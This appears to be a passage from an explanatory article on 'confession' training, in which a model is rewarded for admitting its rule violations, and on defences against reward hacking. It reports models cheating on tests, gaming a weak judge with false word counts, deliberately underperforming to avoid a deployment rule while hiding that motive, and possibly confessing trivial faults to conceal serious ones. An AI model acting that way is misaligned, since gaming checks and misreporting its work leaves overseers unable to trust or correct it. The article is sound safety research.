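The score for the report never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on the tests and admits it, the model keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission.

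OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. If it had broken instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked 8.8% of its violations.

#### Why admitting a cheat might be easier than denying it

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is "the path of least resistance" in a confession, even when it isn't in the task. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating therefore earns more. When the model comes to write its report, the difficulty of the problem no longer matters. If v is the chance that the judge accepts a truthful admission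 and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more whenever

v > d

A model that cheated can identify the line of code it used to cheat, so v, the probability that an admission succeeds, should be high. If the judge accepts half of all denials, admitting earns more reward on average than denying as long as admissions succeed more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by having the same weak judge score both the answers and the confessions, so the model could exploit it for either reward. The tasks set requirements for the number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In a letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words, for example, the model wrote the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence was that long. As the model learned such tricks, the judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The confessions, however,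 became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

#### How a confession can fail

That experiment suits confessions because anyone can check an admitted miscount by counting the words. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes a reply from a critic who doubts the argument will hold for long. If a model reports that its work is fine, the judge has to check the work itself, which is as hard as judging the original answer. A capable model may learn to predict which denials the judge will accept. In the inequality, d would then approach v for the faults that people can't find themselves.

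The model could also confess to something trivial and leave out the serious fault, exploiting in its report the same weakness that the LeetCode models exploited in the task. The SOLiD experiments with trusted reviewers suggest that the outcome will depend on how often the judge catches a lie.

In OpenAI's results so far, when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. On one test of deliberate underperformance, however, confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of those cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

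Confessions also cover only what developers ask about, while a chain of thought may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In many of OpenAI's comparisons, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its performance. Their main advantage is that they still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning, so they may remain useful if newer models need to write down less of their reasoning.

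### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it changes | Can cheating still earn the task reward? | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the loophole | The reward for cheating | Not through that loophole | Other loopholes remain |
| Inoculation prompting | What the model learns from a rewarded cheat | Yes | Similar prompts bring the behaviour back |
| Teaching principles | The habits the model has before reinforcement learning | Yes | The task reward outweighs the habits |
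| Rewarding informative reasoning | The gain from misleading reasoning | Yes | The reasoning reveals the wrong things |
| Confessions | The gain from denying a fault | Yes | The judge can't check a denial |

Some of these defences could support one another. Developers can learn what to repair from a confession that names a loophole, and perhaps from reasoning that accurately describes the code. Repairing the task doesn't take back the reward the model has already earned, so the model still has no reason to deny the cheat. If developers instead subtracted a penalty λ for each admission, honesty would earn more only if v − λ > d, and the confession would become another detector for the policy to evade.

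Training prompts that permit cheating could interfere with confessions. A model that cheats under such a prompt has followed its instructions, so an honest confession would report no violation. Developers who used both methods would have to ask the model how its code passed the tests, as well as whether it followed its instructions.
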